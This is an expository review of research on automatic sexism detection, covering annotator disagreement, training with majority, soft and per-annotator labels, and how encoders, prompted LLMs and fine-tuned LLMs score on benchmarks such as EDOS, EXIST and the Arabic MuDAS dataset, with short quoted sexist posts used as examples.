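It makes sense that people who resent feminism would find fewer posts sexist. The authoritarianism result is more puzzling, especially since it fades among the most authoritarian workers, and Jiang and colleagues have no firm explanation for it. Gender had no significant effect after the correction, and if anything, men called more posts sexist than women did.

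These results deserve little weight because the labels look poor. The workers' agreement was 0.02 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that allows for missing labels, so they agreed hardly more than they would have by clicking at random. Their majority vote matched the original label on 70.8% of the posts, while answering "not sexist" every time would have matched 78%. Some workers may have paid little attention to the questionnaires as well as the posts. Dividing 43 people into several levels of each attitude also left few in each group.

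Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, used tweets from EXIST, a series of competitions on detecting sexism in English and Spanish. Among the 348 people who labelled the English tweets, the share of tweets each person called sexist ranged from 10.5% to 93%. Mohammadi and colleagues sorted these annotators by labelling habits into three groups, whose members called 22%, 44% and 64% of tweets sexist on average.

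None of the recorded personal details (gender, age, ethnicity, education and country) was significantly associated with an annotator's group. The 348 annotators were split evenly between men and women, and each group was split roughly evenly too. However, each annotator labelled only about 57 tweets, and different people saw different tweets, so some of the variation in their labelling comes from the tweets themselves. Similar overall rates also don't rule out differences on particular subjects. For example, men and women might both call 44% of tweets sexist but disagree about whether unwelcome advice is sexist.

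Some evidence points in the other direction. *What Majority Labels Hide*, by Alaa Bazaid and Arkaitz Zubiaga, cites an Arabic dataset called ArMIS, whose three annotators differed in gender and religious belief and judged misogyny in systematically different ways. But three people are too few to tell whether gender, religion or individual temperament was responsible.

Annotators clearly differ in how they label posts, but the evidence that gender explains the difference is weak. A team that hires equal numbers of men and women can't assume it has covered the range of opinion. It would do better to have candidates label the same trial posts and see how much their labels differ.

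### One post, three ways to train

Suppose annotators A and B call "You park really well for a girl" sexist, and annotator C does not. A classifier estimates the probability q that the post is sexist. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce the loss, which is a penalty for q being far from a target value. The three common training methods set this target differently.

Majority labelling sets the target to "sexist" and discards annotator C's dissenting vote. The loss is −ln q, where q is the probability the model assigns to "sexist". It falls from 0.41 when q is 2/3 to 0.05 when q is 0.95, so training keeps pushing q towards 1, as it would if all three annotators had agreed.

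With a **soft label**, the target is the share of annotators who said "sexist", here 2/3. The loss becomes −(2/3) ln q − (1/3) ln(1 − q). It is lowest, at 0.64, when q is 2/3, and rises to 1.03 when q is 0.95, so it penalizes the classifier for being more certain than the annotators were.

A classifier can have a separate output for each annotator while sharing most of its network across them. If annotators A and B label a post "sexist" and C labels it "not sexist", each output is trained on its own annotator's label. After training, the outputs might be 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, which amounts to two votes to one for "sexist". Researchers call this approach *perspectivist* because it keeps each annotator's perspective.

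At the usual threshold of 0.5, all three classifiers would flag the post. The majority-label classifier gives a moderator little sign that anyone disagreed, the soft-label classifier indicates how much disagreement to expect, and the per-annotator classifier also predicts who will disagree.

When a model has a separate output for each annotator, each output is trained only on the posts that its annotator labelled. In EDOS, where three of the 19 annotators labelled each post, that would be about one post in six. The outputs also represent only the people on the original panel.

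### A test on Arabic comments

Bazaid and Zubiaga compared the three methods on MuDAS, their Arabic dataset of 6,731 YouTube comments: 2,257 in Saudi dialect, 2,149 in Egyptian and 2,325 in Moroccan. For each dialect, three native speakers, two men and a woman, labelled every comment. After a pilot with looser rules produced very inconsistent labels, Bazaid and Zubiaga required annotators to be citizens of the country whose dialect they labelled, to have been born there and to live there.

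Their guidelines built on the EDOS definition and described eight types of sexism, along with harmless kinds of comment that annotators might confuse with it. To check the annotators' work, they hid 450 comments with a clear answer among the rest, and each annotator labeled at least 95% of these correctly. When a comment from an earlier batch came up again, annotators gave it the same label 93% of the time on average.

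Even these careful annotators often disagreed:

| Annotators who said "sexist" | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| None of three | 41.6% |
| One of three | 16.1% |
| Two of three | 18.1% |
| All three | 24.3% |

Annotators disagreed on 34.1% of the comments, and kappa was 0.53. More than two in five of the comments that the majority labeled "sexist" had a dissenting vote. The three Moroccan annotators differed most in how readily they used the label, with rates from 33% to 55%. All of them handled the clear cases well, so they probably had different thresholds for calling a comment sexist.

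#### Similar scores, opposite mistakes

Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic encoders on these comments and prompted five large language models to classify them. The strongest LLM, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Terra, had a macro-F1 of 0.799 against the majority labels when its prompt included the annotators' definition and 24 labelled examples. The better encoder, AraBERT, scored 0.771 after training on about 4,600 comments.

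The gap is small and depends on how one combines repeated runs. Averaging the scores of separate runs gives a difference of 0.028 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.053). Combining the runs into one decision per comment gives 0.023, with an interval that includes zero. AraBERT's score may also be inflated, because comments on the same video could appear in both its training and test data.

Both models and the other encoder, MARBERT, were wrong on 30–45% of contested comments, compared with 9–23% of unanimous ones. But a randomly chosen annotator also disagrees with the majority label on a third of contested comments, by definition. In many of the errors on these comments, the model chose the outvoted annotator's label.

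GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too many comments, and false alarms made up 71–86% of its errors, depending on the dialect. It usually flagged comments that only one of the three annotators had called sexist. The encoders flagged about as many comments as the majority of annotators did, but were most often wrong on comments that two of the three had called sexist. They also missed 12–26% of the comments that all three had called sexist, compared with 3–11% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

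Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 89 false alarms that GPT-5.6 Terra raised and both encoders avoided. Of these, 35 gave religious or modesty advice, such as a comment telling a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation and not a choice. All three annotators had labelled that comment "not sexist". Another 22 were neutral debates about gender roles, money or law. The model's prompt included the annotators' definition, so a mismatch of definitions can't fully explain the false alarms, although a looser, gender-neutral definition did make them worse. It is unclear whether the model is biased against religious content or just interprets gender norms differently from these annotators.

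The encoders missed 73 sexist comments that GPT-5.6 Terra caught. In 21 of these, the sexist generalisation was buried in a longer comment. Another 20 prescribed roles for women or praised them in a benevolent way. One gave a wife's duty as "obedience and raising the children". Only one person sorted the errors into types, so the counts for each type are approximate. Although the macro-F1 scores of GPT-5.6 Terra and AraBERT are only 0.03 apart, a platform using GPT-5.6 Terra would wrongly flag a good deal of religious conversation, while one using AraBERT would leave more polite sexism in place.

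Annotator disagreement does not fully explain why some comments were harder to classify. The Egyptian annotators agreed most often, on 70.5% of comments, yet every LLM scored lowest on Egyptian. The mix of contested and sexist comments accounted for at most 0.027 of the score gaps, which ranged from 0.07 to 0.17. Each dialect had its own annotators, so the cause could be the comments themselves, the models' command of the dialect, or what the three Egyptian annotators counted as sexist.

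#### What soft labels gained and cost

The training method hardly mattered for the yes-or-no decision. Averaged over both encoders and the separate dialects, macro-F1 was between 0.751 and 0.755 for all three methods. None of the 16 comparisons between majority-label training and an alternative showed a clear difference.

Bazaid and Zubiaga also measured how closely each classifier predicted the split in annotators' votes. They used a distance equal to twice the gap between the predicted and actual share of "sexist" votes, so 0 is a perfect match and 2 is the largest possible error. The average distance was 0.508 with majority labels, 0.486 with soft labels and 0.470 with one output per annotator. These improvements are modest, and only five of the 16 comparisons showed a clear difference.

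In soft-label training, a classifier that becomes more cautious about everything will do better on contested comments and worse on unanimous ones, a trade-off that the average doesn't show. For the parking comment, which two of the three annotators called sexist, a prediction of 0.95 has a distance of 0.57, while a more cautious 0.70 has a distance of only 0.07. For a comment that all three called sexist, 0.95 has a distance of 0.10 and 0.80 has a distance of 0.40.

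Soft labels brought the encoders' predictions closer to the annotators' judgments on contested comments in seven of eight tests, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six of eight. The encoders had mostly become less certain in general, without learning which comments divide people.

A direct test supports this reading. Given one contested and one unanimous comment, the best encoder's prediction was less certain for the contested one 67% of the time, compared with about 60% for a simple word-counting model and 50% for guessing. Some soft-label encoders also predicted far too much disagreement. AraBERT marked 56% of the Egyptian test comments as contested when only 25% were.

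### Scoring against the spread of votes

If disagreement among annotators is information, tests should reward systems for predicting it, as the EXIST competitions do. In 2023 the organisers collected six labels for each tweet from annotators who varied in gender and age, and scored systems against both the majority label and the distribution of votes.

The two scores ranked the systems differently. Bazaid and Zubiaga recount that, against the distribution of annotators' labels, the best yes-or-no answers scored 57.3 and the best predicted proportions scored 64.2. The team that ranked first on majority labels came 14th to 16th on the distribution. A developer who wants to predict how divided readers will be can't rely on the majority-label ranking to pick a system.

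Still, six votes are a rough measure of opinion. If exactly half of all potential annotators find a tweet sexist, six chosen at random will split three to three only 31% of the time. The rest of the time, a system that correctly predicts an even split will lose points. With three annotators, as in MuDAS, a single vote decides whether a comment counts as contested.

Mohammadi and colleagues tried to model groups of annotators, which gives each output more labels to learn from than one annotator could provide. They fine-tuned one LLM for each of their three groups and had the three models vote. Training was necessary for this. Three untrained copies of GPT-4.1 mini gave the same answer on 97% of English tweets, and describing each group's habits in the prompt only brought that down to 79%. (Jiang and colleagues likewise found that adding descriptions of annotators' attitudes to prompts helped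 some models and harmed others.)

Fine-tuning each model on its group's labels, with some examples shared across groups, mostly worked. It raised the macro-F1 of the models' joint vote from 0.65 to 0.89. Each of the three models also labelled tweets as sexist about as often as the group it represented.

A second round of training, using only tweets on which the groups disagreed, greatly exaggerated their differences. The model for the group least likely to call tweets sexist labelled only 1.5% of them sexist, although the group's members had done so for about 22%. The figure for the model of the group most likely to call tweets sexist went from 64% to 95%. The joint vote still scored 0.86 because these two models' votes cancelled out, so the moderate model's vote determined the result. A good score on majority labels is therefore not evidence that a system represents its annotators' views.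 Including tweets on which the groups agreed prevented the exaggeration.

The groups had fairly few annotators per tweet. For 70% of the English tweets, at least one group had no annotator among the six, and the "view" of either smaller group was often one person's vote.

### One decision in the end

The best argument for giving each post a single label is that a moderator must either remove a comment or leave it up, even when annotators disagree, and users can reasonably expect similar posts to receive similar treatment. The argument is strongest where the platform has a written rule, because a dissenting annotator may have misread the rule or may dislike it, and neither is a reason to enforce it less firmly. Disagreement can also be noise, as much of it probably was among the crowd workers of Jiang and colleagues, and a classifier gains nothing by learning noise.

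The argument for keeping individual votes is that majority rule is a policy, and often one that nobody chose deliberately. In MuDAS, 24% of comments count as sexist if all three annotators must agree, 42% if two must, and 58% if one is enough. A platform that deletes posts automatically might want the first standard, while one that only queues them for review might prefer the last. A platform that receives only majority labels can't make that choice. Majority rule can also repeatedly outvote the same person. MISO-BR and each dialect of MuDAS had two men and one woman as annotators, so the woman's vote alone could never determine a comment's label.

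Building a dataset only from texts with unanimous labels can exclude less explicit misogyny. Passos and colleagues kept the 129 texts their annotators disagreed on because dropping them would have left mainly explicit misogyny to learn from. They expect that every model would have scored higher on the smaller dataset but learned less from it.

Most of this conflict disappears if the dataset keeps every vote and the platform makes its decision later. Storing votes requires almost no extra resources, and several teams already do it. Kirk and colleagues released the individual EDOS labels, and Passos and colleagues mark each text as unanimous or majority. A developer who needs only a yes or no can then reasonably train on majority labels, since the alternatives did no better at that task in MuDAS. Quality checks like the hidden test comments in MuDAS are worthwhile in either case because they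 help separate real disagreement from inattention.

A more ambitious proposal is to let software decide the clear cases and send contested posts to people. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend this for tweets on which their three models disagree. The MuDAS results suggest that it would work poorly for now, because the classifiers in that study would have sent reviewers many comments that everyone agreed on and decided many of the contested ones without human review.

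## Types of model and their scores on sexism benchmarks

AraBERT, a fine-tuned encoder, and GPT-5.6 Terra, a prompted LLM, made nearly opposite mistakes on the Arabic comments in MuDAS. Researchers also fine-tune LLMs, and they still use simple word-counting programs, mainly as a baseline. They can compare all these types of model on benchmarks, which are labelled datasets with a fixed set of test posts.

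### Counting words

A word-count model turns a post into a list of numbers, one for each word in its vocabulary. The usual weighting is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency):

weight = occurrences in the post × ln(number of posts / number of posts containing the word)

Suppose that of 14,000 training posts, 8,000 contain "a", 350 contain "girl" and 20 contain "park". In the sentence "You park really well for a girl", each of these words occurs once, so "a" gets a weight of 0.56, "girl" 3.69 and "park" 6.55. Rare words get large weights whether or not they relate to sexism.

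A simple classifier then multiplies each weight by a number it learned in training and adds up the results. If "girl" is somewhat more common in sexist posts, its number might be 0.3, which adds 1.1. "Park" might have −0.1, which subtracts 0.7. The sum starts at −1.15, the logarithm of the odds that a post is sexist, because 24% of the posts are. If the other words contribute nothing, the total is about −0.7, which corresponds to a probability of 0.33, so the classifier doesn't flag the post at a threshold of 0.5.

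"You really park well for a girl" is insulting because "well for a" implies that girls usually park badly. The model ignores word order, so it misses this and gives "Well, you really park for a girl" exactly the same score. Counting short sequences of words helps a little, but if the model learns from sexist posts to give "for a girl" a high score, it will also score "I bought flowers for a girl" higher.

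### Encoders

An encoder splits the post into words and word fragments and turns each into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Each layer of the encoder recalculates every vector as a weighted mixture of the others, an operation called attention. After a dozen or so layers, the vector for "girl" in "really well for a girl" reflects the words before it, so it differs from the vector for "girl" in "The girl next door has a new bike". A final layer turns the vectors into a probability that the post is sexist.

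Before fine-tuning, encoders are trained at length on ordinary text, typically by predicting hidden words. "Beginner" is a good guess for the gap in "You play well for a ___", so an encoder can learn that the phrase goes with people who are expected to do badly. Fine-tuning then has to connect this pattern to the label "sexist", but the EDOS training set contains only 64 backhanded compliments.

Some developers continue the encoder's word-prediction training on unlabelled posts from the platforms they want to monitor, so that it learns the local slang before they train it on labelled data. Unlabelled posts are cheap to obtain, and no annotators have to read them.

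### Prompted and fine-tuned LLMs

An LLM generates text one word fragment at a time. To get a label, a developer writes a prompt containing the post and a question, then reads the answer. Prompting doesn't change the model, so the label depends on what the model learned about sexism from its training text and on any definition in the prompt. A prompt that also includes a few labelled posts is called *few-shot*.

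An LLM can probably explain what is wrong with the parking remark, but its threshold for sexism may still differ from that of a dataset's annotators. Fine-tuning on labelled posts can train it to label posts as they do. Training all the weights of a large model takes a lot of computing power, so many teams use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the correction might be the product of a 4,096-by-16 matrix and a 16-by-4,096 matrix, which reduces the numbers to train from 16.8 million to about 131,000.

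### Scores on EDOS

Many published scores come from shared tasks, competitions in which all teams train on the same posts and are tested on the same posts. AMI (Automatic Misogyny Identification) in 2018 and HatEval in 2019 were early examples. EDOS, the 2023 competition, had three tasks: deciding whether a post is sexist, assigning sexist posts to one of the four categories, and assigning them to one of the eleven types. Kirk and colleagues supplied several baselines. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

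| System | Sexist or not | Four categories | Eleven types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most frequent class | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Random guessing | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| TF-IDF word counts with XGBoost | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| DistilBERT, a small encoder | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base, further trained on unlabelled posts | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Median competition entry | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
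| Best competition entry | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The word-count baseline scored 0.49, barely better than guessing. This is low even for a word-count model, since the word-based classifier of Wiegand and colleagues scored at least 0.70 on each of their six datasets. The gap may be partly due to subtler posts and partly due to the use of XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees. The 0.49 is therefore weak evidence of how well a carefully tuned word-count model could do.

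The best entry for yes-or-no classification combined two large encoders, DeBERTa-v3-large and TwHIN-BERT-large. The winner for the four categories used Google's LLM PaLM, tuned on the task's labelled posts, and took a majority vote over six runs. The winner for the eleven types used DeBERTa and RoBERTa encoders. All the top entries combined several models or several runs of one model. The top three yes-or-no entries scored within 0.0006 of each other, a difference of one or two test posts, so their order is not meaningful.

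Kirk and colleagues released two million unlabelled posts, half from Gab and half from Reddit. Further training on these posts left DeBERTa-v3-base's yes-or-no score at 0.82 but raised its four-category score from 0.48 to 0.59 and its eleven-type score from 0.15 to 0.32. DistilBERT's scores rose by about 0.02 on two tasks and fell by about as much on the third.

DeBERTa's large gains probably overstate the benefit of further training. Without it, DeBERTa did worse on the finer tasks than the much smaller DistilBERT, which suggests its fine-tuning did not work properly. Rallabandi, Singhal and Seth (2023), in *SSS at SemEval-2023 Task 10*, fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 on the labelled posts alone and scored 0.64 and 0.43 on the two finer tasks, though on the development posts, not the final test. Still, most of the top entries used further training, and entries that used the unlabelled posts had the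 highest average scores.

### Why the scores fall on finer categories

The drop in scores from 0.87 to 0.73 to 0.56 doesn't come from errors carried over from one task to the next, because competitors received only sexist posts for the two finer tasks. A platform that ran the tasks in sequence would do worse than these scores suggest, because every sexist post missed in the first task would also go uncategorized.

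Scores fall partly because guessing gets harder with more classes. On a scale where random guessing gets 0 and a perfect system gets 1, the best entries score 0.77, 0.65 and 0.53. The finer tasks also had only 3,398 sexist posts for training, compared with 14,000 posts for the yes-or-no task.

Rare classes may also lower the scores, because macro-F1 gives every type equal weight. *When in Doubt, Consult* (Alajmi and Pergola, 2025) reports scores for each type from Llama 3.2 3B, a small LLM fine-tuned on EDOS and other data. The model's overall scores were 0.90, 0.63 and 0.42 on the three tasks.

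| Type | EDOS training posts | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive attacks | 717 | 0.57 |
| Aggressive and emotive attacks | 673 | 0.54 |
| Casual use of gendered slurs | 637 | 0.70 |
| Immutable differences and stereotypes | 417 | 0.56 |
| Supporting systemic discrimination | 258 | 0.24 |
| Incitement and encouragement of harm | 254 | 0.63 |
| Dehumanising attacks and objectification | 200 | 0.43 |
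| Supporting mistreatment of individual women | 75 | 0.41 |
| Backhanded compliments | 64 | 0.23 |
| Threats of harm | 56 | 0.22 |
| Condescending explanations or advice | 47 | 0.10 |

The four rarest types average 0.24 and the other seven 0.52. Leaving out the rarest four, which make up only 7% of the test posts, would therefore raise this model's score from 0.42 to 0.52. That is about half of its fall from four categories to eleven types, but only about a fifth of its whole fall from the yes-or-no task. (Other models may have a different profile.)

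Rarity can't fully explain the differences in score. The model scored 0.63 on incitement and 0.24 on support for systemic discrimination, though the two have almost the same number of training posts and exactly 73 test posts each. Threats are the rarest of the four categories, but the model scored higher on them (0.68) than on animosity (0.56), which has almost four times as many posts.

Some types are also hard to tell apart. Kirk and colleagues found that the top systems often confused descriptive attacks with stereotypes about immutable differences. Both make general claims about women, but only descriptive attacks have to be negative. The systems also confused aggressive attacks with casual slurs, which use the same words but differ in whether the writer means to attack women. Kirk and colleagues caution that, because the classes are so uneven in size, it is hard to tell how much of the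 confusion comes from similar content and how much from rarity.

Scores on tiny classes are also noisy. The condescension class has only 14 test posts, so one more correct answer raises its recall by 7 percentage points. Two or three more correct answers in a class that small could have closed the 0.012 gap between first and second place on the eleven types.

Training methods meant to help rare classes have had modest results. Rallabandi and colleagues tried focal loss, which multiplies the usual penalty for each post by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. A post with p = 0.9 then counts for 1% of its normal penalty, while one with p = 0.3 counts for 49%, so training concentrates on the harder posts. Focal loss made no difference on the yes-or-no task and lowered scores on the finer-grained tasks. Giving rare classes extra weight didn't help either.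 Alajmi and Pergola did better by combining several methods, including a class-balanced loss, evenly mixed training batches and extra datasets, but the eleven-type score rose only from 0.37 to 0.42.

The same package raised their yes-or-no score from 0.78 to 0.90, above every entry in the 2023 competition, and a debate between model personas raised it to 0.92. In *RA-DPO*, Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 3B model for the same task. Their best version scored 0.69, or 0.72 after they tuned its threshold, still below DistilBERT's 0.76. The same base model scored 0.72 for one team and 0.90 for another on the same test posts, so evidently we can't tell much about a score from the choice of model without knowing how the team trained it.

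### Scores on EXIST

EXIST, the series of competitions in English and Spanish, uses a wider definition than EDOS. A tweet counts as sexist if it is sexist itself, describes a sexist situation or criticises sexist behaviour. At least four of the six annotators must agree on the label, and the organisers exclude tweets with tied votes from the standard scoring.

The 2025 edition was the latest to include tweets. The table shows F1 on the sexist class alone, so these figures aren't comparable with the macro-F1 scores above. The competition results come from *Overview of EXIST 2025* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2025). The two zero-shot results come from Alajmi and Pergola, who ran the models on the same test tweets.

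| System | F1 on sexist tweets |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned with LoRA (winner) | 0.817 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned with the help of an LLM's explanations (second) | 0.800 |
| BERTweet and RoBERTuito, with uncertain tweets passed to Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B (fourth) | 0.799 |
| mDeBERTa, fine-tuned (55th) | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, zero-shot | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.2, zero-shot | 0.704 |
| Flagging every tweet | 0.570 |

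A fine-tuned LLM ranked first, with encoders close behind. GPT-5.2 with a simple prompt would have placed about 119th of 158 entries in the official ranking. It did no better on EDOS. Its macro-F1 for deciding whether a text was sexist was 0.73, below DistilBERT's 0.76. For classifying sexism into eleven types, it scored 0.34, slightly above the organisers' best encoder but well below the median entry.

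As on EDOS, finer distinctions were harder. The winning Llama model had a macro-F1 of 0.57 in classifying whether a tweet was itself sexist, reported sexism or condemned it, and scored 0.65 in assigning tweets to five overlapping categories of sexism.

The choice of encoder made only a small difference. *NetGuardAI at EXIST2025* (Cotelin, Truică and Apostol, 2025), which describes the mDeBERTa entry, first compared several encoders on tweets, and the best F1 on the sexist class for each was between 0.74 and 0.79. HateBERT, Detoxify and a RoBERTa model for hate speech, all built for abusive language, had no advantage over general encoders. The final entry scored higher in Spanish (0.78) than in English (0.73). The OpenAI models that Wang and colleagues tested showed the opposite pattern, with macro-F1 about 3.4 percentage points lower in Spanish on average. The gap between languages is therefore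 not a fixed property of the dataset, although the two studies used different test tweets and measures.

EXIST dropped tweets in 2026 and kept memes and short videos. Prompted LLMs have done better on memes. In 2025, the best entry for yes-or-no classification used Claude 3.7 and scored 0.78 on the sexist class. Labelling every meme sexist would have scored 0.68, because most of them were.

In *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026*, Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini Embedding 2 to convert each meme in the 2026 meme tasks into 768 numbers, and trained only a small network on top. They ranked first at predicting how annotators' votes would spread over the five categories and fourth at predicting the yes-or-no vote, but 14th at giving a single yes-or-no answer. They had trained the network to predict votes and left the threshold for a "yes" untuned at 0.5, so they could probably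 have ranked higher.

Munisamy, Raguveer and Kuila (2026), in *BioSentinel at EXIST 2026*, relied mainly on the text of the memes. Their encoder, XLM-RoBERTa-base, scored an F1 of 0.42 at classifying the meme author's intention and ranked 49th of 187. They too found that training on the spread of votes improved predictions of the votes, while training on single labels improved single-label predictions.

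The organisers also supplied recordings of brain activity, eye movements and heart rate from people looking at the memes. Fasulo and colleagues applied a simple linear method to the brain recordings and detected no difference between responses to sexist and other memes.

### Nine OpenAI models and five prompts

The comparison by Wang and colleagues, from August 2026, shows how much depends on the prompt. They tested nine OpenAI models on 692 tweets held back from the EXIST 2023 training data, with five prompts:

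- a bare instruction to classify whether the post is sexist
- a definition with EXIST's five categories
- a checklist of five criteria, any one of which makes a post sexist
- a request to act as a trained EXIST annotator
- a request to reason step by step before answering

They ran each prompt with and without five labelled examples, in English and Spanish. The table shows each model's highest macro-F1 across these settings.

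| Model | Best macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| gpt-4o | 0.803 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.792 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.777 |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.772 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.768 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.762 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 0.749 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.746 |
| o3 | 0.573 |

The oldest model came first and one of the newest next to last, but the ranking is less reliable than it looks. Each score is the best of 20 results on the test tweets themselves, which favours combinations that did well by chance. Each score also covers only one language, roughly half of the 692 tweets, so it is uncertain by about 0.05 in either direction. On all 692 tweets, with the checklist prompt, gpt-4o scored only 0.724.

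Average scores across eight of the models (all but o3) were 0.731 with the checklist, 0.728 with the definition, 0.722 with the annotator role, 0.675 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.661 with the bare instruction. Switching from the bare instruction to the checklist raised the average score by 0.07, more than the gap between gpt-4o and gpt-5.4. The bare instruction also gave the most erratic results, probably because each model had to use its own definition of sexism.

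Alajmi and Pergola found something similar when they built up a prompt for Llama 3.3 70B in stages. They measured the results with ICM, EXIST's official score, on which a perfect system gets about 1. A more detailed expert role changed the score little, and slightly lowered it for the legal expert. Adding formal definitions of sexism brought the largest gain for all six roles, raising the linguist's ICM, for example, from 0.45 to 0.58.

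The low score of o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, should be interpreted with some caution. Its average macro-F1 ranged from 0.36 to 0.47 depending on the prompt, and a program that gave every tweet the same answer would score about 0.36. Wang and colleagues think the extra reasoning added noise to the yes-or-no answers, but a technical fault in how the answers were output would produce similar results. In Alajmi and Pergola's tests, Cogito 70B, which can also reason before answering, did slightly better with reasoning than without it.

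### Why a newer model may match the labels no better

A benchmark score measures agreement with particular annotators, so a more capable model may interpret a tweet more accurately and still lose points. In one of EXIST's own examples of a tweet that counts as sexist, the writer condemns sexism by complaining that "the woman was the one quitting her job" for her family. A model that recognizes the criticism and answers "not sexist" is scored as wrong.

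The errors of gpt-4o fit this explanation. With the checklist prompt, it correctly classified 89% of the tweets labelled "not sexist" but only 55% of those labelled "sexist". After fine-tuning on EXIST labels, the figures were 84% and 81%. Part of the improvement came from classifying more tweets as "sexist". Wang and colleagues calculated that the best threshold would have raised the original model's macro-F1 from 0.724 to 0.764 without any training. Fine-tuning raised it to 0.826, so the model also learned something about which tweets these annotators call sexist.

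Training gpt-4o on 554 tweets was enough for a score of 0.800, and 1,661 tweets gave 0.821, about the same as all 5,536. Needing so few examples suggests that gpt-4o could already understand the tweets and probably only had to learn EXIST's conventions.

Fine-tuning hardly improved gpt-4o's accuracy on contested tweets. On the 266 tweets where at least two of the six annotators dissented, gpt-4o was right 61% of the time before fine-tuning, and the successfully fine-tuned versions were right 63–67% of the time. Those versions were right on 91–94% of the other tweets. Contested tweets limit any model's score because six different annotators might well have labelled them differently.

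The comparison includes no model newer than gpt-5.4, so it doesn't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would score. Greater capability alone won't enable a model to match what a dataset's annotators counted as sexist, but a stronger model might make better use of their full guidelines. With the annotators' definition in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra slightly outscored the encoders on MuDAS.

Fine-tuning can also make a model's confidence scores more useful, which matters for the proposal to let software handle the clear cases. When Wang and colleagues had a conventionally fine-tuned gpt-4o label only the half of the tweets it was most confident about, its accuracy rose from 82% to 95%. Two versions trained to prefer the correct label over the opposite one had almost the same macro-F1 as the conventional version, but only 88% accuracy on their most confident half. A platform that wants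 to divide the work between software and moderators should therefore test confidence scores separately, because models with similar macro-F1 can differ in how useful their confidence is. Even with the better version, people would have to read the other half of the tweets.

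## Why implied and benevolent sexism is missed

We can't tell from a macro-F1 score which posts a classifier got wrong. In the yes-or-no task of EDOS, the ten best systems all gave the same wrong answer on 162 of the 4,000 test posts. Kirk and colleagues report that 61.7% of these, or 100 posts, were sexist posts that every system labelled as not sexist. That is about one in ten of the 970 sexist posts in the test.

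The table compares each category's share of the sexist posts with its share of those 100 misses. The last column gives the proportion of each category's posts that all ten systems missed.

| Category | Share of sexist test posts | Share of shared misses | Missed by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced discussion | 10% | 16% | 17% |
| Animosity | 34% | 41% | 12% |
| Threats, plans to harm and incitement | 9% | 9% | 10% |
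| Derogation | 47% | 34% | 7% |

Posts in the two subtler categories, animosity and prejudiced discussion, were about 1.7 times as likely to be missed by all ten systems as threats and derogation. That gap is too large to be due to chance, but smaller than one might expect. Of the 100 misses, 43 came from the more openly hostile categories. One of these was a question about how to learn to choke a woman, and others used slang or old-fashioned insults such as "hag" and "witch".

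The table probably understates how often the systems missed subtle sexism. More than half of the animosity posts in the test (182 of 333) are casual uses of gendered slurs, which are easy to spot. If the systems caught all of these, the 41 posts they missed were among the other 151, a miss rate of 27%. Kirk and colleagues don't break the results down by type of animosity, so the miss rate for stereotypes, backhanded compliments and condescension is unknown, but it is probably between 12% and 27%.

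### Benevolent sexism

The idea that sexism can be friendly comes from psychology. Glick and Fiske (1996), in *The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory*, presented a questionnaire that measures two attitudes separately. Hostile sexism is antipathy towards women. Benevolent sexism feels positive to the person who holds it, but it rests on the belief that women are weaker or suited to a narrower range of roles. Glick and Fiske traced both attitudes to the same three sources:

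- **Paternalism.** The hostile form treats women as less than competent adults whom men should control, and the benevolent form treats them as delicate people whom men should protect.
- **Beliefs about difference.** The hostile form holds that only men are fit to run things. The benevolent form praises women for qualities that men supposedly lack, such as warmth.
- **Heterosexuality.** The hostile form mixes attraction with a wish to dominate, while the benevolent form idealises women as romantic partners without whom a man is incomplete.

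In six studies with 2,250 respondents, people who scored high on hostile sexism also tended to score high on benevolent sexism. Hostile scores correlated with negative attitudes towards women and negative stereotypes about them. Benevolent scores correlated with positive attitudes and stereotypes, but only among men who were not students. The correlation between the two scores is good evidence that the attitudes belong together, but it can't be used to determine whether a particular compliment is sexist.

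Jha and Mamidi (2017), in *When does a Compliment become Sexist?*, made the first attempt to detect benevolent sexism automatically. They searched Twitter for phrases such as "for a girl", "like a man" and "love of a woman", and picked out the benevolently sexist tweets by hand. After they removed retweets, 712 remained. One example is "It's so good that I thought your brother wrote it!" They took hostile and non-sexist tweets from Waseem and Hovy's dataset.

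Jha and Mamidi's word-count model did far better on benevolent tweets (F1 0.80) than on hostile ones (0.48), but this is not evidence that a classifier could find benevolent sexism phrased differently. The benevolent tweets came from searches for a few set phrases, so the model could score well by recognising those phrases, much as the word "football" signalled sexist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's data. Jha and Mamidi acknowledge that their search terms biased the collection and probably missed many forms of benevolent sexism.

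### Harmless words

Classifiers often depend on a few telltale words. In *Call me sexist, but*, Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020) tested this by asking crowd workers to make sexist messages harmless with as few changes as possible. For example, "women are usually not as smart as men" could become "women are usually not as tall as men". Classifiers, including a fine-tuned BERT, did much worse on the edited messages. They had evidently learned which words tend to occur in sexist posts, but much less about what those words mean together.

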